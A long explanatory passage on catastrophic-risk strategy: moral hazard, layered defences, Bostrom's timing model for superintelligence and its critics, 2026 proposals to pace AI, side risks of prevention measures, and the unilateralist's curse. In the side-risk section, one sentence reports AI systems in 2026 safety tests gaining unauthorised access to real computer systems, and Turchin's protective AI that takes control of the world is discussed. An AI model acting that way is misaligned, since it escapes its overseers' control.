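This is fairly good evidence that telling the public about geoengineering does little harm. It is weaker evidence about governments, which may react differently to a working technology than citizens do to reading about one. In one game that Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo describe, players acting as citizens showed no moral hazard, but players acting as policymakers somewhat expected them to. A politician with that expectation might oppose research for no good reason. Issues in Science and Technology's *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard* argues that opposing research itself increases the risks from both climate change and geoengineering.

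A funder can tolerate less moral hazard when the backup is less likely to work, so the danger is greatest when people believe in a backup that will probably fail. Suppose emission cuts remove 40% of some climate risk, and geoengineering would halve the remaining risk if it worked. If geoengineering has a 50% chance of working, it lowers the expected risk as long as it weakens the cuts by less than half. If it has only a 10% chance, weakening the cuts by about 8% cancels the benefit.

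Resilient foods might have a similar effect on disarmament, since governments may keep larger nuclear arsenals if they expect survivors to have enough to eat. Denkenberger and colleagues used the Cold War to estimate the size of this effect. Research on nuclear winter raised the expected death toll of a nuclear war about tenfold, and the reduction in arsenals that followed might have made a war 10% less damaging. They divided 10% by roughly 1,000% to get an elasticity of 0.01, and assumed that about 1% of the benefit would be lost.

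But a food plan that everyone trusted might bring the expected death toll back down by the same factor of ten and undo the whole 10% reduction. War would then be about 11% more damaging. Sandberg estimates that the foods prevent 20% of the loss, so the loss would be 1.11 × 0.8 = 0.89 of what it was. The moral hazard would therefore cut the benefit by nearly half, from 20% to 11%.

Ways of surviving a catastrophe can also conflict with one another. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of which places could best withstand global catastrophes, found that isolation, self-sufficiency and decentralisation all help but often conflict with other sources of resilience. Even Australia, which does well across the widest range of scenarios, would need trade and international cooperation. A country that cut itself off to keep out a pandemic could lose some of that trade and cooperation.

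### Measures that reinforce each other

If two layers of defence can each stop half of a 20% risk, the first alone reduces it to 10%. Adding the second reduces it to 5% if the layers fail independently, leaves it at 10% if they always fail together, and eliminates it if each layer stops exactly the cases the other misses. The second layer can therefore reduce the risk by anywhere from 0 to 10 percentage points, depending on how much its failures overlap with the first layer's.

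Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concluded that it is usually best to invest significantly in all three of their layers: prevention, response and resilience. One reason is diminishing returns. Suppose that halving a layer's failure probability costs $1 billion the first time, $2 billion the second and $4 billion the third. Spending $7 billion on one layer pays for three halvings, which reduce a 20% risk to 2.5%. The same money pays for two halvings in each of two layers and one in the third. These five halvings reduce the risk to about 0.6%.

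The 2022 food study cites this framework in support of resilient foods, because most spending on nuclear risk goes to prevention. One American agency was due to receive $2 billion for non-proliferation in 2021. But the study uses the framework to argue for equal spending on each layer, which follows only if halving the risk costs the same at all three. A funder who also wants to avoid catastrophes that humanity would survive has reason to spend more on prevention, since a refuge doesn't prevent them.

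Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also described risk factors, conditions that weaken the layers but don't themselves threaten extinction. If each of three layers fails half the time, 12.5% of threats get past them all. If political breakdown raises each failure probability to 60%, 21.6% get past. A measure that prevents the breakdown protects all three layers, so analysts will undervalue it if they count its effect on only one.

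The same arithmetic applies to the three overall strategies Turchin described: putting everything into one plan, working on many layers at once, or combining plans that help each other. In this table, the starting risk is 20%.

| Strategy | Risk left |
|---|---|
| One plan that stops 80% of the risk | 4% |
| Two layers that each stop half, independent | 5% |
| Two layers that each stop half, failing together | 10% |
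| Two layers, the first raising the second's success to 60% | 4% |
| The same, with a 10% chance that both collapse | 5.6% |

Turchin thought a single plan makes sense if its expected utility exceeds that of all the others combined, and cited Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that a beneficial superintelligence would solve every other problem. A single plan has to stop 75% of the risk to match two independent layers that each stop half of it, and 87.5% to match three. Few proposals have evidence for success rates that high. This argument applies to humanity's total effort, and Turchin noted that individual actors may still choose one plan. A small donor can give everything to one plan because others will fund the rest.

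Overlap matters much less when every layer is weak. If two independent layers each stop a tenth of a 20% risk, 16.2% remains, barely more than the 16% that would remain if they never overlapped. If the layers always fail together, 18% remains, so with weak measures it is more important to avoid a shared cause of failure than to avoid duplication.

Turchin's example of plans that help each other was Elon Musk's combination of AI research, solar energy and a Mars colony, which share money and technology. Sharing can raise the chance that each succeeds, but it also means that one bankruptcy or political quarrel could end both projects in a pair. In the table, the first layer's help to the second lowers the remaining risk from 5% to 4%. If the chance of such a joint failure is more than about 6%, the funder would do better with two unrelated layers.

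Turchin's preferred combination has this kind of weakness. He would rely on international cooperation to prevent catastrophes, and on refuges, including nuclear submarines, if cooperation fails. But cooperation might fail because of a war between nuclear powers, and navies would then want the submarines for fighting.

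## Delaying a dangerous technology: the costs and benefits of waiting

Slowing down a dangerous technology makes every unfinished defence more likely to be ready in time, but it also postpones the technology's benefits, and some people die before they arrive. The best length of delay therefore depends heavily on whether one counts only people alive now or also future generations.

### The cost of delay when the future is vast

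In his 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argued that each year of delay in developing technology gives up an enormous number of possible lives, because a civilisation that spread through space could support far more people than Earth can. As a share of the whole future, though, the loss is tiny. If that future would last a billion years at a constant value, a ten-year delay loses one part in 100 million of its value. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves one part in 100, enough to justify a delay of up to 10 million years. Bostrom concluded that even very long delays can be right if they lower existential risk.

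Humanity should not necessarily delay a dangerous technology forever. A war or a pandemic could destroy humanity in the meantime, and the technology might have helped to prevent that.

### Counting only people alive now

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, arrives at much shorter delays by counting only the interests of people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligent AI that did what people wanted might cure most diseases and reverse ageing.

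His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes that everyone's chance of dying stays at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy as long as

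(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which means that *x* can be as high as 97%.

The result depends on superintelligence curing ageing. If it only extended the average remaining life from 40 to 60 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the limit would be 67%.

### How long to wait

The choice between now and never leaves out the option of waiting until the launch is safer. The following rule is a simplified version of Bostrom's timing model. Let *m* be the rate at which people die, *k* the rate at which safety work lowers the risk of a launch, and *p*₀ the risk today. A person alive now benefits only if they live until the launch and then survive it. If the launch comes after *T* years, the chance of both is

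e^(−*mT*) × (1 − *p*₀ × e^(−*kT*))

Waiting slightly longer lowers the first factor at a proportional rate of *m* and raises the second at a rate of *kp* ÷ (1 − *p*), where *p* is the risk at that moment. The best time to launch is when these two rates are equal, at a risk of

*p* = *m* ÷ (*m* + *k*)

and the time it takes to get there is ln(*p*₀ ÷ *p*) ÷ *k*. If the risk is already below that level, there is no reason to wait.

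A remaining life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to *m* = 0.025. If *k* is 0.1, so that the risk falls by almost 10% a year, it is best to launch when the risk has fallen to 0.025 ÷ 0.125 = 20%. A risk that starts at 50% takes about 9 years to fall that far. Bostrom's full formula, which also counts the years people live before the launch, gives 9.5 years.

For someone who counts future generations, the main drawback of waiting is the chance that something else ends humanity first. If that chance is 0.1% a year (*m* = 0.001), it is best to launch when the launch risk has fallen to about 1%, which takes 39 years. The table shows the effect of each delay.

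| Years of delay | Risk at launch | Chance that a person alive now lives to benefit | Chance that humanity survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 20% | 64% | 79% |
| 20 | 7% | 57% | 91% |
| 39 | 1% | 37% | 95% |

Waiting 20 years instead of 9 lowers the chances of a person alive now by 7 percentage points and raises humanity's by 12. Someone who cared mainly about their own generation, but would give up a tenth of its chances to help later generations, would therefore wait about twice as long as Bostrom's assumptions imply.

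The speed of safety progress matters too. The next table also starts from a risk of 50%.

| Rate of safety progress, *k* | Best wait, people alive now | Best wait, future generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | None | 170 years |
| 0.05 | 8 years | 65 years |
| 0.1 | 9 years | 39 years |
| 0.5 | 5 years | 11 years |
| 1 | 3 years | 6 years |

Bostrom found the same pattern as in the middle column, with the longest waits when safety progress is neither very slow nor very fast. When progress is very slow, too many people die during the wait for too little extra safety, and when it is very fast, the work is soon done. Someone who counts future generations should wait longest when progress is slow, unless it is so slow that other dangers build up faster than this one shrinks.

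Bostrom's model gives everyone a 2.5% chance of dying each year. This probably overstates how many people would die during a short delay, because most people alive today are too young to die soon. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of the world's population. With *m* at 0.0075, the best wait rises from 9 years to about 20. People alive now will die at a higher rate as they age, so the best wait is probably between these two figures. Even on Bostrom's moral assumptions, that is longer than his model suggests.

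Better medicine would also make waiting less harmful. If doctors could raise remaining life expectancy to 100 years without superintelligence, *m* would fall to 0.01 and the best wait would be 17 years.

### Impatience, quality of life and caution

Bostrom then varied the value of the years gained. Some people care less about a benefit the further away it is, which economists represent with an annual discount rate. Life after superintelligence might also be better as well as longer. For an initial risk of 50% and a *k* of 0.1, his formulas give these waits:

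| | Later life equally good | Later life twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 9.5 years | 9.3 years |
| 3% a year | 11.6 years | 6.7 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait in the first column because it reduces the value of distant centuries, while the danger of dying at the launch is close. In the second column, it shortens the wait because an impatient person also dislikes postponing a better life. However good life after the launch is, the wait in this example never falls below 3.4 years at a 3% discount rate, because people must survive the launch to enjoy that life.

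Most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, so an extra year presumably matters less to someone who already has many. Bostrom represented this by raising the number of discounted, quality-adjusted years to the power of 0.74, a typical value from health economics. This lengthens the 6.7-year wait to about 8.5 years but has little effect on the choice between now and never. Applying the same power to lives of 40 and 1,400 years lowers the acceptable risk only from 97% to 93%. A 10% risk would become too high only if the power fell to about 0.03.

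People also have conflicting interests in the timing of a launch, which averages obscure. By the simplified rule, a person who expects to live 10 more years should want an immediate launch, even at a 50% risk, while a person who expects 60 more should want to wait 12 or 13 years. Bostrom pointed out that the old, the sick and the poor generally have less to lose and more to gain, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch.

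### Pausing after the capability exists

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Before AGI exists, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which results will carry over. Once they have AGI, they can probe it under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their work. Bostrom expected very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for perhaps another year, and then diminishing returns.

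An invented example shows why this favours a late pause. Suppose the risk is 20% when AGI becomes possible, and *k* is 2 for the first six months and 0.5 for the following year. The risk falls to 7.4% in the first six months. At the slower rate, the best launch risk is 4.8%, and reaching it takes about ten more months, so the pause lasts about 16 months. If *k* was only 0.05 before AGI became possible, the best launch risk at that stage was 33%, so a pause then would have lost more lives than it saved.

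In Bostrom's scenarios, it is often best to pause for months or a few years once the system exists. In some, it is also best to speed up the work before that point, to reach the period of rapid safety progress sooner.

The best policy may be to let safety test results determine when to launch, rather than fix a date in advance. Bostrom modelled a decision-maker who thinks the initial risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers run a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the chance of failing a test equals the risk at that moment. If we ignore progress between tests, one pass lowers the average estimate from 50% to about 20%, and one failure raises it to about 80%. The decision-maker can then launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, but this helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad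 result.

### How a badly run pause can do harm

The only drawback of delay considered so far is the time lost. Bostrom listed fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do other damage. Developers might move to countries with looser rules, or governments might exempt their armed forces, which would shift the work into secret military programmes. If a pause came too early and nothing happened, people might refuse to pause again when a pause was needed. Hardware and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, leading to a sudden and more dangerous jump in capability when it ended.

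The harm a pause does depends on who pauses. A company that is ahead of its rivals can spend some of its lead on extra precautions, and its pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. This needs no new authority, but Bostrom noted that current leads are only a few months. A government moratorium can last longer but carries a greater risk of bureaucracy and military exemptions. An international ban with strict inspection could close those loopholes, but it could also become permanent, because there would be nowhere left to develop AI, and the inspection system might grow into a global tyranny. Bostrom thought two closely matched countries might still agree to a short pause in large training runs, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres were idle.

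A permanent ban on advanced technology would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's 2013 definition, so its probability counts toward the side risk, *c*. A pause can justify more side risk when the danger it is meant to reduce is greater. With an initial risk of 50%, the 39-year wait raises humanity's chance of survival from 50% to 95%, and would be worthwhile even with a 40% chance of ending in such a catastrophe. With an initial risk of 5%, the best wait is 16 years and raises the chance of survival only from 95% to 97.4%, so a side risk of about 2.5% would cancel the benefit.

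### Objections to Bostrom's model

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström objects most to leaving future people out of the calculation. Many people alive now care about what happens after their deaths, so a calculation that ignores future generations also ignores the wishes of existing people. Bostrom did consider people's concern for others, but only for those already alive. He thought old people's wish for their grandchildren to have more time would roughly cancel young people's wish to save their grandparents.

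Häggström also doubts that the model reflects what people want for themselves. He expects most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. If so, it is paternalistic to impose the gamble on them on the basis of a calculation that they would gain. He would ask for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

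Bostrom has replied that he does not claim only existing people matter. He regards that view as one possible part of a more complicated ethics, and thinks it useful to work out what each part implies. He also points out that governments give little weight to people in the distant future. Bostrom says in the paper that the analysis does not support any particular policy. Häggström had expected this defence and finds it too convenient, because Bostrom chose to publish this calculation first and leave the one about future generations for later. The objection has some force, since including future generations lowers the acceptable launch risk in the earlier example from 20% to 1%.

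Another objection is that the simplest model adds up years of life across people. A footnote in the paper allows the launch risk to mean the expected share of the population that dies. The model then treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people. In both cases the average is 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, which is more than 40. Few people would accept killing 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Yet for anyone who cares about the future, a 97% chance that everyone dies is even worse, because in the other case the surviving 3% could have descendants.

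Bostrom answered that the simplest model shows only when life expectancy rises, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, and that a lottery would leave survivors and victims with extremely unequal lives. These are fair replies about the lottery, but they do less to defend the later models, in which very long lives for survivors still make up for a large chance that everyone dies. Avoiding that result would require valuing lives differently or assuming much stronger caution than Bostrom did.

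### Growth in exchange for risk

Charles Jones's 2024 paper *The A.I. Dilemma* models a related choice, in which a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant risk of extinction each year. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer.

In a simplified example, incomes grow by 10% a year while AI runs, and there is a 1% annual chance of extinction. The planner can stop at any time and keep the income reached so far. Let *v* be the value of a year of life, measured in years of income, and suppose it is 6 today. Running AI slightly longer is worthwhile as long as 10% is greater than 1% × *v*, so the planner should stop when *v* reaches 10.

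If doubling someone's income halves the value of an extra dollar to them, *v* reaches 10 only when incomes have risen 55-fold. That takes 40 years, during which the total risk of extinction is 33%. If doubling their income cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter, *v* reaches 10 when incomes have risen by 57%, and the planner stops after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%. As people get richer, they have more to lose and less use for extra money, and the faster this happens, the sooner the planner stops accepting the risk.

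Jones also found that the planner should tolerate much more risk if AI lowers death rates. The reasoning is the same as in Bostrom's simplest model. Doubling life expectancy would justify a risk of up to 50% even if nobody became richer.

In Bostrom's model, the danger comes at a single launch and shrinks as people wait. In Jones's, the danger continues for as long as AI runs, and stopping ends it without making AI safer to restart. Tom Houlden extended Jones's model in 2024 to include growth without AI and safety progress from pausing or from investment. Both additions should make a pause more attractive. If incomes would rise anyway, AI only brings the gains sooner, and if a pause makes AI safer, the planner can get most of those gains later at lower risk.

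In Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, by contrast, faster growth can improve the long-run chance of survival, even if it raises the risk at first. This is because faster growth shortens the period when societies can already build dangerous technology but are not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety.

### Proposals made in 2026

In AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a forecast. According to Axios' *First look*, several companies in several countries would develop AI slowly and openly under the plan, so that the final advance takes perhaps a decade instead of a year. Kokotajlo told Axios that the delay would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems that superintelligence poses. In a video about the scenario, Rodriguez and Cox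 say that people would use the decade to solve alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend), spread the technology's power widely and keep the process reversible. They add that economic growth would still be very fast, so the delay would not postpone all of AI's benefits.

At the present death rate, about 7.5% of the world's population would die during a ten-year delay. With an initial risk of 20%, the delay saves lives among people alive today if it cuts the risk to about 13% or less. A two-year delay only has to cut it to about 19%. Both calculations assume that superintelligence would end nearly all deaths as soon as it arrived, which favors an early launch.

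Other proposals call for longer delays. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, with no fixed end date, until development can proceed without catastrophic risk. The coalition would track AI chips to verify compliance. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, a critic who wanted a much longer delay hoped to use it to raise human intelligence, so that wiser people could decide what to do next. A defender of the scenario replied that such a large increase across the whole population was very unlikely even in 60 years. Another critic warned that researchers might find an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, in which case limits on large data centres would delay it less than they seem to.

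Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, asks for less in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argues that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from such weak models, whereas current models are an excellent source of evidence. In terms of the simplified rule, he believes *k* was low in 2023 and is high now. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his other uses for the time: better operations at AI companies, more testing, and research into what happens inside the models.

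In November, Amodei (2026) proposed legal speed limits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to stop AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving themselves. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) disagreed about how much a short delay can achieve. He does not believe researchers are a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help, and thinks making the risk very small would take many years.

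Even if Amodei is right about the speed of safety research, a year or two may not be the best delay. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and halves with every two years of work. By the simplified rule, someone who counts only people alive now should wait about 3 years, and someone who counts future generations should wait about 12, slightly longer than the delay in *AI 2040*.

Competition may rule out such a long wait. Lifland thinks America's lead over China is far too short for it, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused and was determined to race, he would resume development, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead.

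## The risks that prevention measures themselves create

A pause that drives AI research into secret military programmes could raise the risk it was meant to lower. Turchin concluded that every plan for preventing catastrophe carries risks of its own.

The most powerful measures also tend to be the most dangerous. Turchin discussed a protective AI that takes control of the world and wrote that "the best instrument of risk prevention is itself the main risk". He saw the same problem in world government. He argued that prevention needs control over the whole Earth, because any unsupervised region could shelter a dangerous project. An institution with that much control can do harm on the same scale. He added that large institutions often predict badly and then use too much force, so better forecasting would let them act earlier and more gently.

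### How side risks arise

A measure can cause a catastrophe in at least five ways:

- It malfunctions. Turchin's examples include a "nanoshield", a worldwide defence against hostile microscopic robots, which could itself go out of control. A protective AI could fail the first time anyone switches it on. In 2026, tests meant to make AI safer themselves led to AI systems gaining unauthorised access to real computer systems.
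- Somebody misuses it. A world government could become a totalitarian dictatorship, and space stations built as refuges could lead to space weapons. A rocket that can push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it.
- It provokes rivals. An attempt to take control of the world with a friendly AI could start a war between AI systems.
- It spreads dangerous knowledge. Researchers who study a pathogen in order to defend against it may publish something that helps an attacker.
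- It speeds up the danger. Research that strengthens defences may also bring forward the date when people can build the weapon.

A measure can malfunction or be misused only once it exists, so for these risks it makes sense to scale the side risk *c* in the combined formula by the implementation probability *i*. But other harms can occur without implementation, since rivals can start a war over a failed attempt, and published knowledge stays public even if its authors abandon the project. A measure that speeds up the danger also brings the baseline risk forward, which makes every other unfinished defence less timely.

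### How much side risk a measure can bear

A measure breaks even when humanity's chance of survival is the same with it as without it:

(1 − c) × (1 − (R + o) × (1 − t × s)) = 1 − R

Solving for c gives the break-even side risk:

c* = 1 − (1 − R) ÷ (1 − (R + o) × (1 − t × s))

The invented international authority raises the chance of surviving the ordinary dangers from 80% to 83.2%, so its c* is 1 − 0.8 ÷ 0.832, or about 3.8%. That is a low limit for a measure that would avert half of the catastrophes that would otherwise occur while it is in place. The invented refuge, which removes only 2.7% of the baseline risk, breaks even at about 0.7%.

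The next table gives c* for measures that don't weaken any others (o = 0).

| Share of baseline risk removed (t × s) | R = 5% | R = 20% | R = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | 1.2% | 4.8% |
| 20% | 1.0% | 4.8% | 16.7% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| 100% | 5% | 20% | 50% |

A measure is harmful overall if its side risk is larger than the risk it removes, even if it works perfectly. At a baseline risk of 10%, the authority's break-even side risk falls to about 1.3%, so its side risk of 2% makes it harmful.

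Making a measure safer can reduce total risk as much as making it more effective. For example, cutting the authority's side risk from 2% to 1% has the same effect as raising its probability of success from 50% to 60%.

It is hard to show that an institution is safe enough. If the hazard is constant, the authority would be in place for about 43 years of the century, so a side risk of 3.8% is about 0.09% a year. Showing with 95% confidence that such institutions fail less often than that would take about 3,300 years of operation without a failure. No world government has existed, so the estimate has to come from judgment.

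A side risk that is probably small can still be too large on average. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the authority's side risk is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 30%. The average is 3.9%, just above the break-even point, so the authority would do slightly more harm than good in expectation, even though its side risk is probably below that point.

### Nuclear explosives against asteroids

When a danger is very unlikely, even a tiny side risk can cancel the expected benefit of a measure against it. *Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection* (Baum, 2019) examines such a case. A nuclear explosion might deflect an asteroid, but a programme to prepare for this might also make nuclear war more likely.

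For asteroid risk, Baum counted only what nuclear explosives would add to other deflection methods. Less controversial methods may be enough for many missions, so nuclear explosives may be needed only for the largest asteroids and those due to hit soonest, which are rare but very destructive.

On the other side, he considered how an asteroid defence programme might affect nuclear disarmament and the use of nuclear weapons in war. Such a programme gives governments a reason to keep nuclear weapons they might otherwise give up. A Scientific American article described a NASA report on deflecting asteroids, which Congress ordered in 2005, as a counterargument to abolishing nuclear weapons.

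Even if a programme led governments to keep more weapons, it is unclear whether this would raise or lower the risk from war. Nuclear weapons make a major war more destructive, but they may deter countries from starting one. Baum's paper, which he called a first attempt at a complex topic, therefore reached no firm conclusion about the net effect. In a summary published by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), which he directs, he judged that nuclear deflection would tend to increase total risk, but said he had low confidence in this judgment.

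Using nuclear explosives against asteroids could also affect the risk of nuclear war, and even a tiny effect could outweigh the protection from asteroids. As a rough calculation, suppose that the explosives would remove the whole one-in-a-million risk of an extinction-level impact this century, and that nuclear war has a 1% chance of causing extinction in the same period. The programme would then do more harm than good if it raised the risk from nuclear war by more than one part in 10,000, from 1% to 1.0001%. If it lowered that risk by more than one part in 10,000, the effect on war would be its main benefit. Nobody can estimate the effect of a space programme on nuclear war that precisely.

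The calculation changes once astronomers find an asteroid on a collision course. Suppose it has a 90% chance of causing extinction and nuclear explosives have a 50% chance of stopping it. The break-even side risk is then 82%, so almost any side risk would be acceptable. The case against nuclear deflection therefore applies mainly to a permanent programme and is much weaker against using existing weapons in an emergency. However, a mission improvised after the asteroid is found is less likely to work.

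Asteroid defence can also have good side effects. According to *Accounting for violent conflict risk in planetary defense decisions*, officials might mistake an asteroid impact for an attack, and a major concern is that such false alarms could start a nuclear war. Better asteroid tracking and better communication between astronomers and military officials could help prevent these mistakes. This is a reason to value detection more highly than we would for its effect on impacts alone.

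### Faster science

Scientific progress can help defenders and attackers at the same time. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) compared a world in which science continues as usual with one in which it stops for a year. He worried that science may soon let small groups engineer viruses far deadlier than natural ones. A year of progress makes people richer and healthier but also brings that danger a year closer.

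In the simplest version of the model, a parent decides whether to delay the danger by a year. Without the delay, their child and grandchild face an extra year of danger, and both lose their expected lives if a catastrophe happens in that year. But the grandchild also benefits from an extra year of science, which raises lifetime welfare by about 0.13% through higher income and 0.26% through longer life. If *d* is the annual chance of dying in such a catastrophe, the expected losses and gains are equal when 2*d* = 0.39%, so *d* is about 0.2% at break-even.

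Clancy's more detailed models put the break-even annual risk of death at 0.13% to 0.15%. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and subject experts debated and forecast long-run risks. Clancy calculated that the superforecasters' answers implied an annual risk of death of about 0.002%, and the experts' about 0.04%. Both are well below the break-even value, so faster science would be worthwhile if these catastrophes could kill many people but never end civilisation.

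The answer is less clear when the model includes extinction. The table gives the annual chance of extinction that Clancy derived from each group's forecasts for the dangerous period. It also shows how valuable the long-run future has to be, in years of the world's present welfare, before a year of faster science does more harm than good.

| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of extinction | 0.00016% (1 in 625,000) | 0.02286% (1 in 4,375) |
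| Break-even value of the future | 19,000 to 91,000 years | 95 to 470 years |

The two groups' extinction rates differ by a factor of about 140. At the experts' rate, bringing the danger forward by a year adds about 0.023 percentage points of risk, roughly a twentieth of the risk that the invented refuge removes. At the superforecasters' rate, the added risk is negligible by comparison. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. Only 14 of the experts specialised in biosecurity, so their median is a weak basis for stopping science, but they could be right, and that is still a reason for caution.

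Better science might make the dangerous period safer as well as bringing it forward. Clancy calculated that a programme equivalent to an extra year of progress would have to cut the annual extinction risk by about 2%, in relative terms, to avoid raising the total risk of extinction. In his model, the dangerous period has about a 2% chance of ending each year, for example because AI transforms society, so it lasts 50 years on average. Starting it a year earlier makes it one year longer, and a 2% cut in the annual risk offsets the extra year. The result is almost the same whichever group's extinction rate one uses.

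A year of science usually lowers ordinary mortality by about 0.26%, an eighth of the necessary cut. General improvements to science are therefore unlikely to reduce extinction risk by as much as they increase it, but a programme aimed at vaccines or outbreak detection might.

The 2% figure assumes that scientific progress brings the start of the danger closer but not the end. If faster science also brings forward the defences that end it, the dangerous period comes earlier but does not get longer. Some evidence supports this possibility. About 5% of new academic papers published after May 2020 concerned Covid-19, so researchers can change direction quickly in a crisis. The experts' forecasts also imply that the annual chance of an engineered pandemic killing more than 1% of humanity will fall from 0.41% in 2030–2050 to 0.13% later in the century. Clancy noted that nobody knows how much of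 this expected fall comes from science.

A pause may also come too late to help. If researchers have already published everything an attacker would need, pausing science delays only its benefits.

### What risk is acceptable when everyone is exposed

If survival is all that counts, an experiment that can't prevent any catastrophe has a break-even side risk of zero. Physicists faced this problem around 2000, when some people worried that a new particle collider at Brookhaven in New York might create "killer strangelets", a hypothetical form of matter that would consume the Earth. Two groups of scientists argued that theory made this extremely unlikely. They also pointed out that the Moon and the stars have survived similar collisions caused by cosmic rays.

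The groups used this evidence to calculate upper bounds on the risk. One group's main bound was 1 in 50 million over the collider's ten years of operation, and the other's most cautious bound was 1 in 100,000. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) multiplied these figures by the world's population of 6 billion. The bounds guarantee only that expected deaths are no more than 120 and 60,000 respectively. Kent thought that no government would have approved a collider that was certain to kill 120 people, and that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certainty of killing the expected number.

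Kent then compared the bounds with British rules on nuclear waste, which call for reducing the risk of serious harm until it is below one in a million a year. Such an accident might typically kill about five people. Killing everyone would mean about 6 billion deaths, roughly a billion times as many, so a consistent policy would allow an annual risk of no more than about 10^−15. The limit tightens to about 10^−22 if future generations are counted, assuming that 10 billion people could live on Earth at any time for another billion years.

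An upper bound on the collider's risk is different from an estimate of it, since the true risk may have been zero. Kent accepted that it was zero if current theory is right. But he argued that anyone relying only on an upper bound should ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were as high as the bound.

The main objection to Kent's limits is that they leave out the benefits. Kent thought this partly fair for colliders, whose discoveries might one day save lives. The objection is much stronger for prevention measures, because their purpose is to lower the same risk. A limit of 10^−15 a year would rule out the international authority even if its side risk were one in a million and it removed 4 percentage points of risk, so c* is a better limit for such measures.

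The risks from separate projects add up. This is a problem for the argument, made by others, that a new risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risks people already face, such as a large asteroid impact. A hundred projects that each just met this standard would together be about a hundred times as dangerous as the asteroids.

Kent's advice about who should judge the risk applies to prevention measures too. One of the two groups at first described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew the remark after he criticised it. He recommended agreeing on acceptable bounds before anyone proposes a specific experiment, starting safety research well in advance, and including experts with no stake in the result. The founders of a world government or the builders of a protective AI would have a much larger stake than the physicists did.

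### When any one of many actors can go ahead

A harmful measure may be carried out despite careful analysis if many people can each launch it on their own. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagined twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks it would do more good than harm and goes ahead. The most optimistic country therefore decides for all twenty, even if they all want only what is best for the world.

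Suppose that cooling the planet would be harmful, with a true value of −1. Each country's estimate of that value contains an independent random error, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A country goes ahead if its estimate is above zero, which has a probability *p* of about 16%. The probability that at least one of *N* countries goes ahead is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If each country judges correctly 84% of the time, the probability that at least one implements a harmful measure is about 50% with four countries, 58% with five and 97% with twenty. The implementation probability i in the combined formula therefore approaches 100% as the number of countries grows, even though most of the people who study the measure reject it.

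The same problem can block good measures when everyone has to agree. If a treaty has a true value of +1 and any of five countries can veto it, there is a 58% chance that at least one will do so by mistake.

Countries that make the same mistakes are less exposed to the curse. If all twenty relied on one climate model and made the same error, the chance that any of them went ahead would be 16%, the same as for a single country. But relying on one model is a poor solution, because if it were wrong, every country would be wrong too.

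Bostrom and colleagues proposed three remedies. The simplest is for the actors to share their evidence and discuss it before anyone acts. This may not be possible if they don't know who the others are or if the evidence is dangerous to share, and they may still disagree afterwards.

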